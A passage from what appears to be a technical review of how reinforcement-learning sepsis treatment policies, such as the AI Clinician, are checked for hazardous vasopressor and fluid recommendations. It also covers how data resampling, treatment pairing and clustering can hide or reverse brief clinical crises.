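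For each hazard, the team then worked backwards through the clinical workflow to find causes. They found 19 ways a patient might receive a sudden change of vasopressor dose, and checking the recommended doses covers only some of them. Five came from the model's design or training, such as a poorly chosen reward or unsuitable training data. The rest included a kinked line, a failed pump, a nurse's arithmetic error, test results from the wrong patient, and a doctor accepting bad advice because it came from a computer.

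### Four hazard scenarios for the AI Clinician

Researchers defined hazard scenarios for the AI Clinician four years after its publication. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) traces the work to Yan Jia, who was reviewing the system under AMLAS and noticed that it had no hard rule against recommending an obviously dangerous treatment. The clinicians on the team, including Matthieu Komorowski, then listed treatments they considered indisputably dangerous.

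Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, report the result. There are two drugs, and a doctor can give too little or too much of each, which makes four scenarios. Two of them use the central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is. The team counted how often each condition arose among 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, and how often the clinicians had then made the hazardous choice:

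| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Decision points in this condition | Clinicians' hazardous choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 (3.0%) | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Excess vasopressor | MAP above 95 | Over 0.65 µg per kg per minute | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Untreated low volume | MAP of 55 or less and CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 (0.07%) | 356 (53.9%) |
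| Excess fluid | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Over 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 (1.0%) | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in three of the scenarios. In the rarest, untreated low volume, the difference was not statistically significant, but with only 661 decision points the test would not have detected a gap smaller than about five percentage points. Since doctors don't agree on what counts as low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison over a range of mean arterial pressure (MAP) thresholds.

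The team then tried to make the policy safer by changing its reward. They subtracted 30 points whenever a clinician in the training data had made one of the hazardous choices, and trained a new policy. They arrived at 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy's behaviour. Across all four scenarios the clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous choices, or 2.2% of all decision points. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the clinicians. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, so either 1,000 decisions fall under two scenarios or one of the published figures is slightly off.)

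A reduction of 12% is modest for treatments that the team calls obviously dangerous. The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, the two outcomes were 200 points apart, so a 30-point penalty is equivalent to a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The policy will still choose a hazardous treatment if the treatment's estimated survival benefit is larger than that, and estimates from a handful of patients can easily be wrong by 15 percentage points. The penalty also applied only to hazardous choices that clinicians had actually made. If no clinician had ever given the maximum dose of vasopressor to patients in a particular state, the training data contained no penalty for that dose in that state.

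Another likely reason is that the AI Clinician gives a single recommendation for each cluster of patients. A cluster may contain some patients with a MAP of 52 and others with a MAP of 60, and a treatment that counts as hazardous for the first group may be acceptable for the second.

A hard rule that overrode the policy would have removed all 18,929 hazardous choices. It would also have made the count useless as evidence about the policy, because any policy would pass with the rule in place. The validator would then need other scenarios to test the policy itself.

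Festor and colleagues report that making the policy safer barely reduced its performance. Off-policy evaluation gave the retrained policy a median value of 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians. These estimates are too implausible to support the claim, since they imply that almost no patients would die under the original policy and that half die under the clinicians. The two policies' values are also not strictly comparable, as the team notes, because the penalties lower the retrained policy's score. The hazard counts, which don't depend on these estimates, are more trustworthy.

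### How far to trust the counts

The counts also have weaknesses. Festor and colleagues counted hazardous choices in the same records they had used for training, where a policy is likely to perform best. They also tested the retrained policy on the same four scenarios for which they had penalized it, and the clinicians who chose those scenarios included developers of the system. Under AMLAS, verification should use data that the developers have never seen.

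The significance tests also overstate the evidence because they treat every decision point as independent. A patient whose MAP stays at 50 for hours contributes many nearly identical decision points, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of such patients than to the number of decisions. Resampling whole patients instead of single decisions would give a more accurate margin of error.

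Adding up hazardous choices across the four scenarios can hide a failure in one of them, just as an average return can. Untreated low pressure makes up nearly three quarters of the clinicians' hazardous choices. Even if the retrained policy had chosen wrongly at all 661 decision points with low pressure and low volume, its total would have stayed below the original policy's. A validator should report results and set a limit for each scenario.

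The thresholds are debatable, as the team acknowledges. The guideline target for MAP is 65, so a threshold of 55 picks out only severe cases. It misses an untreated patient with a MAP of 57, although most intensive-care doctors would want to treat her. Raising the threshold to 65 would include her, but it would also include many patients whose slightly low pressure is harmless. CVP is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient needs, but Festor and colleagues used it because the records held nothing better. Their scenarios also leave out dangers that are only loosely recorded in the data, such as giving a large volume of fluid to a patient with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

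It is more troubling that, according to the table, the clinicians "failed" more than half the time by leaving a MAP below 55 essentially untreated. Many of these decisions probably had reasons that the records don't show. The alternative is that the scenario really does identify indefensible care, and that experienced staff at a leading teaching hospital provided it at 15,630 decision points.

Festor and colleagues suggest some reasons why doctors left low blood pressure untreated. They tried to exclude patients after doctors had withdrawn active treatment, but they expect that some dying patients remained, whose low pressure staff had chosen not to treat. They also trained a model to predict which patients went untreated. Those patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so their doctors may have accepted a low reading because they otherwise looked well. The excess-vasopressor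 scenario also has legitimate exceptions. For example, after certain brain haemorrhages, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

Such cases distort the comparison in the policy's favour. Suppose that 10,000 of the clinicians' 15,630 choices in untreated low pressure were deliberate and correct. A policy that treated all of those patients would appear to avoid 10,000 hazards but would actually give 10,000 unwanted treatments. Making fewer hazardous choices than clinicians is therefore a weak standard. It would be better to judge the policy against the clinicians' error rate rather than the raw count. Clinicians could estimate that rate by reviewing a sample of the flagged decisions with the patients' notes. Festor and colleagues did not estimate whether patients fared worse after a hazardous choice, because this would have run into the problems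 of off-policy evaluation again.

The most basic limitation is that the recorded states come from patients treated by clinicians, and a learned policy would lead to different states. Suppose clinicians face a MAP below 55 in 30 of every 1,000 decisions and make the hazardous choice in 16 of those. A learned policy, tested on the same 30, makes it in 12 and looks safer. But if the policy gives too little vasopressor early on, it might produce 60 such decisions per 1,000. At the same error rate, it would then make 24 hazardous choices, 50% more than the clinicians. Counting hazardous choices in recorded states can't reveal this, because it tests only the policy's response to critical states that occurred under clinicians' care.

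### Sudden changes of dose

Some hazards involve more than one decision. Imrie and colleagues argue that a policy's individual actions are hard to classify as safe or unsafe, and that analysts should examine sequences of actions. A norepinephrine dose that is reasonable on its own may be dangerous if the patient was receiving ten times as much a moment ago. A sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse within minutes, while a sharp rise can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

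Jia and colleagues tested for this in an earlier neural-network policy for sepsis. Its designers had rewarded it for improvements in organ function and lactate as well as for survival. For each of 2,160 test patients from MIMIC-III, Jia and colleagues found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive steps. They called a change hazardous if it exceeded 0.75 µg per kg per minute, roughly the gap between no vasopressor and the top dose level. Clinicians had made a hazardous change in 60 patients (3%), while the policy recommended one for 756 patients (35%).

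The researchers then added the change from the previous dose to the description of the patient's state, so that the policy could take it into account, and penalised large changes during training. The modified policy recommended a hazardous change in 170 patients, or 8%. This is a much larger improvement than the AI Clinician's retraining achieved, and it was measured in patients outside the training data.

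The researchers required that sudden changes "shall be close to clinician practice" and judged that the modified policy met this requirement. That judgement is generous, since the policy's rate of 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. They had not set a numerical threshold in advance, and without one it is easy to accept whatever rate the policy achieves.

Their threshold also misses a large drop in dose. The policy chooses among five dose levels, which the researchers represent by their median doses: 0 for the lowest, 0.04 for the next and 0.786 for the highest. A drop from the highest level to zero is a change of 0.786 and counts as hazardous, but a drop from the highest level to the next-to-lowest, a change of 0.746, does not, although it removes about 95% of the drug. The count also combines rises and falls. A patient whose MAP has just fallen to 45 may need a steep rise,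 and a policy that never changed the dose would pass this test perfectly while failing to treat her. A validator should count falls and rises separately, note the MAP at the time, and consider the results alongside those for untreated low pressure.

Jia and colleagues built these results into a safety case. Its top claim is that the risk of giving fluid and vasopressors in sepsis is under control. Narrower claims support it, and each must be backed by further claims or evidence. The claim about sudden dose changes, for example, rests on separate barriers against harm: the model's design, the choice of training data, the test on 2,160 patients, an explanation of which patient features drive the recommendations, alarms on the infusion pump, and staff judgement. In the proposed workflow, a doctor writes down her own dose before seeing the policy's recommendation, then decides.

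The researchers marked two branches of the safety case as undeveloped, the one on fluids and the one covering the other vasopressor hazards, so the top claim is not yet established. Marking these gaps is an advantage over reporting a single estimated value, which doesn't show readers which hazards remain unexamined. But a tidy diagram can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. For instance, the claim that the policy's behaviour makes clinical sense rests on a simpler model that the team trained to imitate the policy, and on a ranking of the features that model used.

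### Hazard checks in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have begun to reuse these scenarios. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, present SepsisAgent, a language model that proposes doses, consults a learned simulation of the patient and then settles on a treatment. They compared it with other policies on 725 stays from MIMIC-IV that they had kept out of training. Their definition of underdosing closely follows Festor and colleagues' scenario for untreated low pressure, and their definition of overdosing follows the one for excess vasopressor. The table gives some of the results, with a doubly robust estimate of each policy's value:

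| Source of the doses | Estimated value | Hazardous underdosing | Hazardous overdosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 0.35% | 0.19% |
| AI Clinician | 5.98 | 0.53% | 2.34% |
| WD3QNE, a later reinforcement-learning policy | 8.72 | 1.11% | 1.49% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 0.08% | 0.14% |

The AI Clinician and WD3QNE both had higher estimated values than the clinicians but made more hazardous choices of both kinds, which a ranking by value alone would have hidden. The result also reverses Festor and colleagues' finding, since the AI Clinician in this study overdosed about 12 times as often as the clinicians. Neither study refutes the other, because the data, the patients and probably details of the reconstructed policy differed. A favourable hazard count for one version of a policy evidently can't be assumed to hold for another, so each retrained version needs its own count.

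Wu and colleagues did not use the two hazard rules in training, which makes SepsisAgent's low rates more persuasive than a score on scenarios it was trained on. But the training was not fully independent of the rules, because it penalised breaches of the sepsis guideline, including failure to start a vasopressor when the MAP stays below 65 after fluid. A policy that has learned to follow that guideline will seldom leave a MAP below 55 untreated.

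The percentages also look smaller than they should, because they appear to be shares of all recommended treatments. If the MAP was below 55 at 3% of decisions, as in Festor and colleagues' data, then underdosing at 0.35% of all decisions amounts to about 12% of those where it was possible. Counting by stay also gives a higher rate. In a sample of 241 stays, where four emergency-medicine experts checked the flagged cases, SepsisAgent overdosed in two (0.8%), compared with 0.14% of individual treatments.

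Other recent work sets limits on the patient's condition instead of pairing a condition with a treatment. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) requires an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and at least 0.5 mL of urine per kilogram per hour. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) limits lactate to 8.5 mmol/L. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses graded penalties for lactate, starting at 2 and reaching their maximum at 6, and for a MAP above 85. A patient with a lactate of 7 would therefore incur the benchmark's maximum lactate penalty but fall within the 8.5 limit, so a claim that a policy satisfies its safety constraints is hard to interpret without the thresholds.

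Limits of this kind are also harder to test. A patient may arrive with a lactate of 9, already over the limit before the policy has recommended anything. To test whether a policy keeps patients within the limits, an analyst must predict how they would fare under it, which hazard scenarios don't require.

### Checking the states a policy would reach

Researchers can examine the crises that a policy would itself cause by letting it act inside a model of the disease. Gross (2026) did this in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, using a public benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. The benchmark has 716 patient states and gives the probability of moving from each to any other under each of 25 treatments. Once a policy fixes the treatment in every state, a program can calculate the exact probability, within the model, that a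 patient will ever reach a particular condition.

The same program can find the best and worst results that any policy could achieve. Survival in the model ranged from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.5% under the best. No policy could reduce the chance of entering a state with low blood pressure, defined as the lowest quarter of MAP values, below 52.7%. For low pressure combined with severe organ failure, the minimum was 18.7%. Analysts can use such figures to separate crises caused by a policy from those the disease makes unavoidable. They could also use this method to calculate how often a policy would let MAP fall below 55 and then leave it untreated, which can't be learned by counting recorded states.

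The calculations are exact only for the model. Its probabilities come from recorded care, so they are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Each state is also a cluster described by its average values, so a state with an average MAP of 60 may include patients with a MAP of 45. Gross presents the work as a demonstration of the tool and draws no clinical conclusions.

Gross trained a policy that reached 87.5% survival, the best possible in the model, but testing which patient features it relied on exposed a fault that the survival rate didn't show. In 93.4% of the states, the most important feature was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may largely have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organs and blood pressure. This would do little harm while a patient is stable, but it could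 be dangerous when her condition suddenly changes and the last dose is no longer a good guide to the next.

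## How data preparation can erase brief crises

An analyst can check a policy's response to a MAP below 55 only if such values remain in the prepared data. Hospitals record measurements and treatments at irregular times, but most learning methods need regular steps, so researchers divide each stay into windows of equal length and summarise each one. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 used data converted to regular steps in this or a similar way. In sepsis research the window is usually four hours, as in the AI Clinician, and its summary may not show a 20-minute collapse in blood pressure.

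### A 20-minute collapse in a four-hour window

Consider an invented patient with a steady MAP of 72 on norepinephrine at 0.10 µg per kg per minute. At 10:00 her pressure starts to fall. At 10:08 her nurse raises the dose to 0.30, and by 10:20 the MAP is back at 72. The nurse then returns the dose to 0.10 before noon. During the collapse, the MAP in each minute is:

| Time | MAP, minute by minute (mm Hg) |
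|---|---|
| 10:00–10:04 | 66, 60, 55, 51, 48 |
| 10:05–10:09 | 46, 45, 44, 43, 42 |
| 10:10–10:14 | 42, 43, 45, 48, 51 |
| 10:15–10:19 | 55, 59, 63, 67, 70 |

Her MAP is below 55 for 12 minutes. The 20 values add up to 1,043, and the other 220 values between 08:00 and 12:00 are all 72, so the four-hour average is (1,043 + 220 × 72) / 240, or 70.3. Shorter windows preserve more of the fall:

| Window | Average MAP |
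|---|---|
| 10:00–10:15 | 48.6 |
| 10:00–10:30 | 58.8 |
| 10:00–11:00 | 65.4 |
| 10:00–12:00 | 68.7 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 70.3 |

Only the 15-minute average would meet the condition for untreated low pressure in Festor and colleagues' hazard scenarios. Even the one-hour average is above the guideline target of 65. The depth of the collapse has little effect on the four-hour average, because 20 minutes is a twelfth of four hours. If her heart had stopped and her MAP had been zero for all 20 minutes, the four-hour average would still have been 66.

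Real charts seldom hold a value for every minute, so a short collapse may be missing from the data even before averaging. *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions* (Shah, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) examined 78 children on machines that take over the work of the lungs and sometimes the heart. Monitors had stored each child's mean arterial pressure (MAP) every five seconds, and these data showed 13,936 three-minute periods in which MAP stayed below the tenth percentile for the child's age. With one value every 15 minutes, the count fell by 73% to 3,803. The ordinary hospital chart gave 3,471.

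Much of this drop probably comes from the counting method. An hour of steady low pressure contains 20 three-minute periods but only four 15-minute readings, so the count can fall by 80% even when the chart captures the episode. But the median share of low readings was higher in the chart (13.5%) than in the five-second data (10.4%), perhaps because staff record more values during long periods of instability. A chart may therefore over-represent long crises and miss short ones.

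### Treatments paired with the wrong moment

Data preparation can also scramble the order of events. A four-hour summary of a patient's condition includes measurements taken after her doctors chose the treatment, which they did at the start of the window or partway through. If an analyst pairs the summary with the treatment from the same window, the program learns as if the doctors had seen the whole summary before choosing. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues described the consequence for vasopressors. A patient's mean arterial pressure can plummet, respond to the drug and recover within one window, so the program may learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

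According to Emory University, *Off by a Beat* (2026), a study by its computer scientist Shengpu Tang and three colleagues, found the misalignment in 80% of the papers examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis, including the team's own earlier work. In the study's simulations, a policy trained on misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and left mortality unchanged. Correcting the alignment lowered simulated mortality by 8–10%. The size of that benefit depends on how well the simulation represents sepsis, but the ordering error exists regardless of the simulation. If the test data have the same misalignment, evaluation will not expose it.

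The correction is simple. Suppose that the windows start at times $t_0, t_1, t_2$ and so on, and that the state $s_k$ summarises what the staff had recorded by the end of window $k$, at time $t_{k+1}$. The matching treatment $a_k$ should then be

$$a_k=\text{treatment given in }[t_{k+1},\,t_{k+2}),\quad\text{not in }[t_k,\,t_{k+1}).$$

So the analyst pairs each summary with the treatment in the next window. Some newer work already does this, including the language-model policy by Pei and colleagues.

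The corrected alignment stops information from the future leaking into the state, but Frost and colleagues point out that it can reverse cause and effect. If a crisis and the response to it fall in the same window, the treatment appears to follow from the previous window's condition, and the crisis that prompted it appears to be its result. The invented patient shows the difference, assuming that her MAP was also 72 in the windows before and after:

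| Pairing | State | Highest norepinephrine dose | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | Average MAP 70 (08:00–12:00) | 0.30 | Average MAP 72 (12:00–16:00) |
| Corrected alignment | Average MAP 72 (04:00–08:00) | 0.30 | Average MAP 70 (08:00–12:00) |
| Real decision time | MAP 43 at 10:08 | 0.30 | MAP 72 at 10:20 |

Under the corrected alignment, a stable patient seems to have received three times her usual dose and then got slightly worse, because the data now place the drug that ended her collapse before the collapse itself.

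Such reversals are likely whenever staff respond quickly. If a response comes $d$ minutes after a crisis begins, and the crisis is equally likely to begin at any point in a window of $W$ minutes, the chance that both fall in the same window is $1-d/W$. For a delay of eight minutes and a four-hour window, that is 97%. Reversals are therefore most likely in the worst emergencies, because staff respond to those fastest.

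### Reversed and hidden events in insulin records

Frost and colleagues measured the problem in 12,238 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV who were on continuous insulin infusions. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so nurses usually raise the rate after a high reading and lower it or stop the infusion after a low one. The team found 39,342 readings above 10 mmol/L followed by an increase, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 readings below 3.9 mmol/L followed by a decrease or a stop, with a median delay of eight minutes. The team then used the corrected alignment to divide the records into windows of one to four hours.

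More than 70% of these pairs came out in reverse order. The share was high even with one-hour windows and rose as the windows widened. This fits the formula above, which for a 14-minute delay gives 77% with a one-hour window and 94% with a four-hour window.

Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose. For example, readings of 3.0 and 9.0 mmol/L average 6.0, which is normal, although 3.0 is dangerously low. Many windows contained two or more changes in insulin rate, which averaging turned into a single dose that no one had chosen.

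Glucose is an imperfect proxy for blood pressure because nurses measure glucose intermittently, while an arterial line measures MAP continuously. But norepinephrine acts within minutes, and clinicians often respond to a collapse quickly, so the same reversal should be at least as common for vasopressors.

### The trial on 30 virtual patients

Frost and colleagues tested whether the learning methods could tolerate reversed pairs. They used the UVA/Padova simulator, which models people with type 1 diabetes and is accepted by the US Food and Drug Administration as a substitute for animal studies. They simulated ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, using 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. Each simulated stay lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose became extremely low or high.

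The team first trained a program by trial and error inside the simulator to play the part of a competent clinician. They deliberately chose a version that achieved only about 70–80% of the program's best performance, so that the learned policies had room to improve on it. The intervals between its decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. From ten million recorded steps the team then made four data sets:

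- the original, with the real decision times;
- an interpolated version, which treated every ten-minute step as a new decision;
- a version averaged over two-hour windows;
- a version averaged over four-hour windows.

They trained three methods on each. One only imitates the simulated clinician. The other two, implicit and conservative Q-learning, are offline reinforcement-learning methods designed to improve on the clinician while staying close to the recorded treatments. They repeated each training run 50 times and had the resulting policies treat the test patients at irregular intervals.

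Both reinforcement-learning methods did best when trained on the original data, and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Performance fell with interpolation, fell further with two-hour windows and was worst with four-hour windows. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original data.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the failure. On the original and interpolated data, its estimates were close to the returns that the policies later achieved in the simulator. On the averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, probably because these data contain sequences of events that never happened, and both the policy and the evaluation learned from them. Ordinary sepsis research has no later test on known patients to reveal this discrepancy.

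Interpolation preserved the order of events but caused a different problem. A policy trained on ten-minute decisions learns to choose doses that can be corrected ten minutes later. When the next decision comes two hours later, a dose suited to ten minutes can do harm. The policies trained on interpolated data also performed worse than expected when they could decide every ten minutes, perhaps because each extra decision was another chance to reach conditions that the training data did not cover.

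The exact figures may not apply to sepsis. The simulated patients had only a few measurements, so averaging may have removed a larger share of the useful information than it would in a full hospital record. The decision times were random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Decisions were 65 minutes apart on average, so a four-hour window merged nearly four of them, which may be more than in many hospital stays. The trial also did not include methods like the AI Clinician, which first estimates how patients move between states and then computes a policy. Still, the simulated deterioration was large, even though the team had used the corrected alignment.

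### Two remedies and a compromise

Tang and colleagues keep the regular windows but change which treatment is paired with each state, while Frost and colleagues use the real times of decisions instead of regular windows. The results from Frost and colleagues show that correcting the alignment leaves a serious fault in place. They don't show that the correction is useless, because the study did not compare it with the older pairing of treatments and states.

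Keeping the real times requires a learning method that allows for intervals of different lengths, known as a semi-Markov decision process. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, the regression target for a treatment becomes

$$r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the discounted reward collected during the interval, $s'$ is the state at the next decision and $V(s')$ is its estimated value. With γ at 0.999 per minute, the method multiplies the value of a state one hour later by 0.94 and that of a state four hours later by 0.79. It can therefore tell a brief dose from a long one.

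Deciding what counts as a decision is harder, because a chart shows when a nurse changed a dose but usually not when she looked at the patient and decided to leave it alone. In *Insulin4RL*, a public data set of 376,310 decisions from 12,209 MIMIC-IV patients, Frost and Harris (2026) place a decision at every glucose reading, because that is when a clinician would most likely ask a system for advice. They then check whether the insulin rate changed between five minutes before the reading and 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next reading if that came sooner. If the rate hardly changed, they record a decision to maintain the rate.

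MAP, which a monitor may display continuously, has no equally natural rule. Adding a decision whenever the MAP crosses a preset threshold would be safer than placing decisions only where a vasopressor dose changed. Using dose changes alone would leave out every untreated collapse, and those cases are the most important to include in a hazard count.

A less demanding compromise is to keep the windows but store more than an average for each. According to *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026), an analyst evaluating a single decision can safely merge two patient histories only if, for every treatment that matters to the evaluation, the ratio of the policy's probability of choosing it to the clinicians' probability is the same in both. Otherwise the merged data can be consistent with several values of the policy, and adding more patients will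 not settle which is right.

Suppose doctors raise norepinephrine in 80% of windows with a collapse and 2% of windows without one, and both kinds average a MAP of 70. A policy that sees only the average raises the dose with probability 0.2 in both. The ratio of the policy's probability to the doctors' is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 with a collapse and 0.2/0.02 = 10 without one, so the condition fails. If one window in 100 contains a collapse, 29% of the dose increases occur in windows with a collapse, and the drug will appear to cause deaths among patients with normal pressure. *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) had already identified the bias from fixed time steps as a form of confounding, which is error that arises when something missing from the data affects both treatment and outcome.

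One well-chosen extra number can restore the lost information. Lee and colleagues used minute-by-minute step counts from a study of physical activity to ask whether each person had walked fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. With 30-minute windows, they could not answer for 33–51% of the 6,590 moments tested, depending on where the windows began. Even five-minute windows left more than 6% unresolved. Adding the 40-minute total resolved every case. For blood pressure, the analyst could store each window's lowest MAP (42 for the invented patient) to preserve the collapse, and the MAP at each dose change (43) to show that the collapse began before the drug was given.

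### Shorter steps

Shortening the windows is a more familiar option. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays, using the corrected alignment throughout. They also tested each policy on data with other step lengths. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its recommendation for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they assumed that its first recommendation lasted the whole window.

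Survival earned 100 and death 0, so a value can be read as a percentage surviving. The clinicians' value was 94.1. These are the results for policies trained with a fixed model of the clinicians' habits, with values from weighted importance sampling:

| Training step | Value on one-hour data | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
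| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang judged the one-hour and two-hour policies the best and most stable overall, but the evidence for this is modest. On one-hour data, the 95% intervals for the one-hour policy (93.5 to 97.9) and the eight-hour policy (91.6 to 96.4) overlap. The four-hour policy has the highest value in the table, but that value is based on the equivalent of only 26 patients. The pattern changed when the researchers modelled the clinicians' habits with a neural network instead. The four-hour data hardly separate the policies, so a team that tests only on those data could easily conclude that the step length makes no difference.

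Shorter steps also make importance sampling harder, because each stay contains more decisions at which the policy and the doctors can differ. For the policies in the table, the effective sample size was between 26 and 50 on one-hour data but above 300 on eight-hour data. An analyst who uses shorter steps may therefore keep more crises in the data but get less precise estimates of how a policy would affect survival.

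These values are averages over all patients, so they can't show which step length is safest in a crisis. Even a one-hour step is too long to preserve the invented patient's collapse. To compare the same patients at every step length, Sun and Tang had to leave out stays with less than eight hours of data, including any that ended in an early death.

### Merging patients into clusters

Even if the low MAP is still visible after averaging, the AI Clinician's next step, clustering, can merge a rare, dangerous condition with a common, harmless one.

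The usual method, k-means, assigns each summary to the cluster with the nearest centre, measuring distance across all the variables. Suppose 48 variables vary independently and each is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two randomly chosen patients then averages 2 × 48 = 96. If the standard deviation of MAP is 12 mm Hg, a fall from 72 to 45 mm Hg is 2.25 standard deviations and moves the patient's summary by a squared distance of about 5. A patient whose pressure has just collapsed, but whose laboratory results have not yet changed, can therefore stay in the same cluster and get the same recommendation.

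*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) used clusters and acknowledges that clustering limits the detail of the states and mixes somewhat different patients. Jeter and colleagues add that a cluster based on the current window does not capture trends. A falling MAP of 62 and a rising MAP of 62 may count as the same state, though they call for different treatment.

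The clusters also depend partly on chance, because k-means begins from randomly placed centres. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times on the same data with new starting centres. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time, give or take 5 points. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

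Some of this disagreement may be harmless. Several treatments can have nearly equal estimated returns in a stable patient, and switching between neighbouring dose levels counts as disagreement even if the doses are similar. The experiment did not separate stable patients from critical ones, but a validator can repeat it and report the agreement for each hazard scenario. If one run recommends a high dose of vasopressor for a patient with a MAP of 50 and another recommends none, the recommendation depends on the random start rather than on her condition.

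### Checking the prepared data

The most direct check is to count crises before and after preparation. The analyst defines a crisis, for example as a MAP below 55 for at least five minutes, finds every episode in the most detailed records available, and counts how many remain recognisable after each preparation step. Each continuous episode should count once, to avoid the problem with three-minute periods in the study by Shah and colleagues. For every episode that staff treated, she should also check that the low pressure still comes before the drug in the prepared data.

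The count should start before data cleaning, because filters for implausible values can remove real emergencies. Shah and colleagues deleted MAP readings below 20, along with sudden jumps that lasted less than five minutes, which often occur when staff draw blood through the arterial line. Frost and Harris excluded decisions that changed the insulin rate by more than 5.5 units an hour. These rules are sensible for most purposes, but a MAP below 20 may also be a cardiac arrest, and an unusually large dose change may be a response to an emergency. Clinicians can review a sample of the deleted values to estimate how often the filters remove real emergencies.

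Missing treatment records need the same attention. If a chart omits a dose, a patient who recovered because of the drug will appear to have recovered with less of it or none.

The other check is to prepare the data differently and evaluate the policy again. The analyst can use shorter windows, as Sun and Tang did, keep the real decision times, or move the start of every window by an hour, which should not change the advice much for a patient whose condition is steady. If the estimated value drops sharply under any of these changes, the original estimate depended on the preparation. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the chart behind all the versions may never have contained the short crises.

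Hazard counts should use the finest data too. For the invented patient, the analyst would give the policy her condition at 10:08, with a MAP of 43, and look up the recommended dose. If the policy was trained on four-hour averages, its training data may include few values that low, so the recommendation may have little basis. If its developers intend it to give advice only at 08:00 and 12:00, it will give none during the collapse, and the validation can support its use only if clinicians remain responsible for care between those times.

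## Measuring whether the records cover critical states

Data can show how a policy would handle a crisis only if some of the recorded patients had that crisis and received the treatment the policy recommends. Even data that preserve every crisis may not meet this requirement. The same records can therefore cover one policy well and another hardly at all.

A validator should check separately whether the critical state occurs in the records, whether doctors gave the recommended treatment there, and whether they kept to the policy's course for the rest of the crisis. In a hypothetical test set of 6,000 patients with sepsis, 60 (1%) have a crisis, with a MAP below 55 despite norepinephrine. The policy always recommends the highest vasopressor level for them, but doctors chose that level only 10% of the time. These records contain the critical state and occasional use of the treatment, but almost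 certainly no full course of it.

### Patients in the critical state

Coverage should be measured by the number of distinct patients, because one long crisis can produce many nearly identical decisions. If 60 patients in crisis account for 300 critical decisions, and three of them account for 120, then 40% of the evidence about crises comes from three people. The training and test records should be counted separately, because a policy can't have learned much about a crisis from five training patients, even if the test set contains 60.

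Measured coverage also depends on how finely the analyst describes the state. Suppose a cluster with an average MAP of 60 contains 200 patients, 80 of whom received no vasopressor, and all 80 had a MAP of 58 or more. Giving no vasopressor looks well covered in this cluster, at 40% of patients, but the cluster contains no examples of it for patients with a lower MAP, such as 50.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the worst ambiguity that merging different patients can cause. In the earlier example, doctors raised norepinephrine in 80% of windows with a collapse and 2% of windows without one, while the policy, which was given the same average MAP for both, raised it in 20% of each. If the outcome is survival, the formula gives 0.56, meaning that in the worst case the merged records would be consistent with survival rates 56 percentage points apart. Adding patients would not narrow this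 range. Coverage measured on summaries can therefore mislead, and the analyst should measure it on the most detailed description available.

### The recommended treatment

Statisticians call the minimum requirement *positivity*. Wherever the policy might give a treatment, doctors must have had some chance of giving it too:

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad\pi_e(a\mid s)>0.$$

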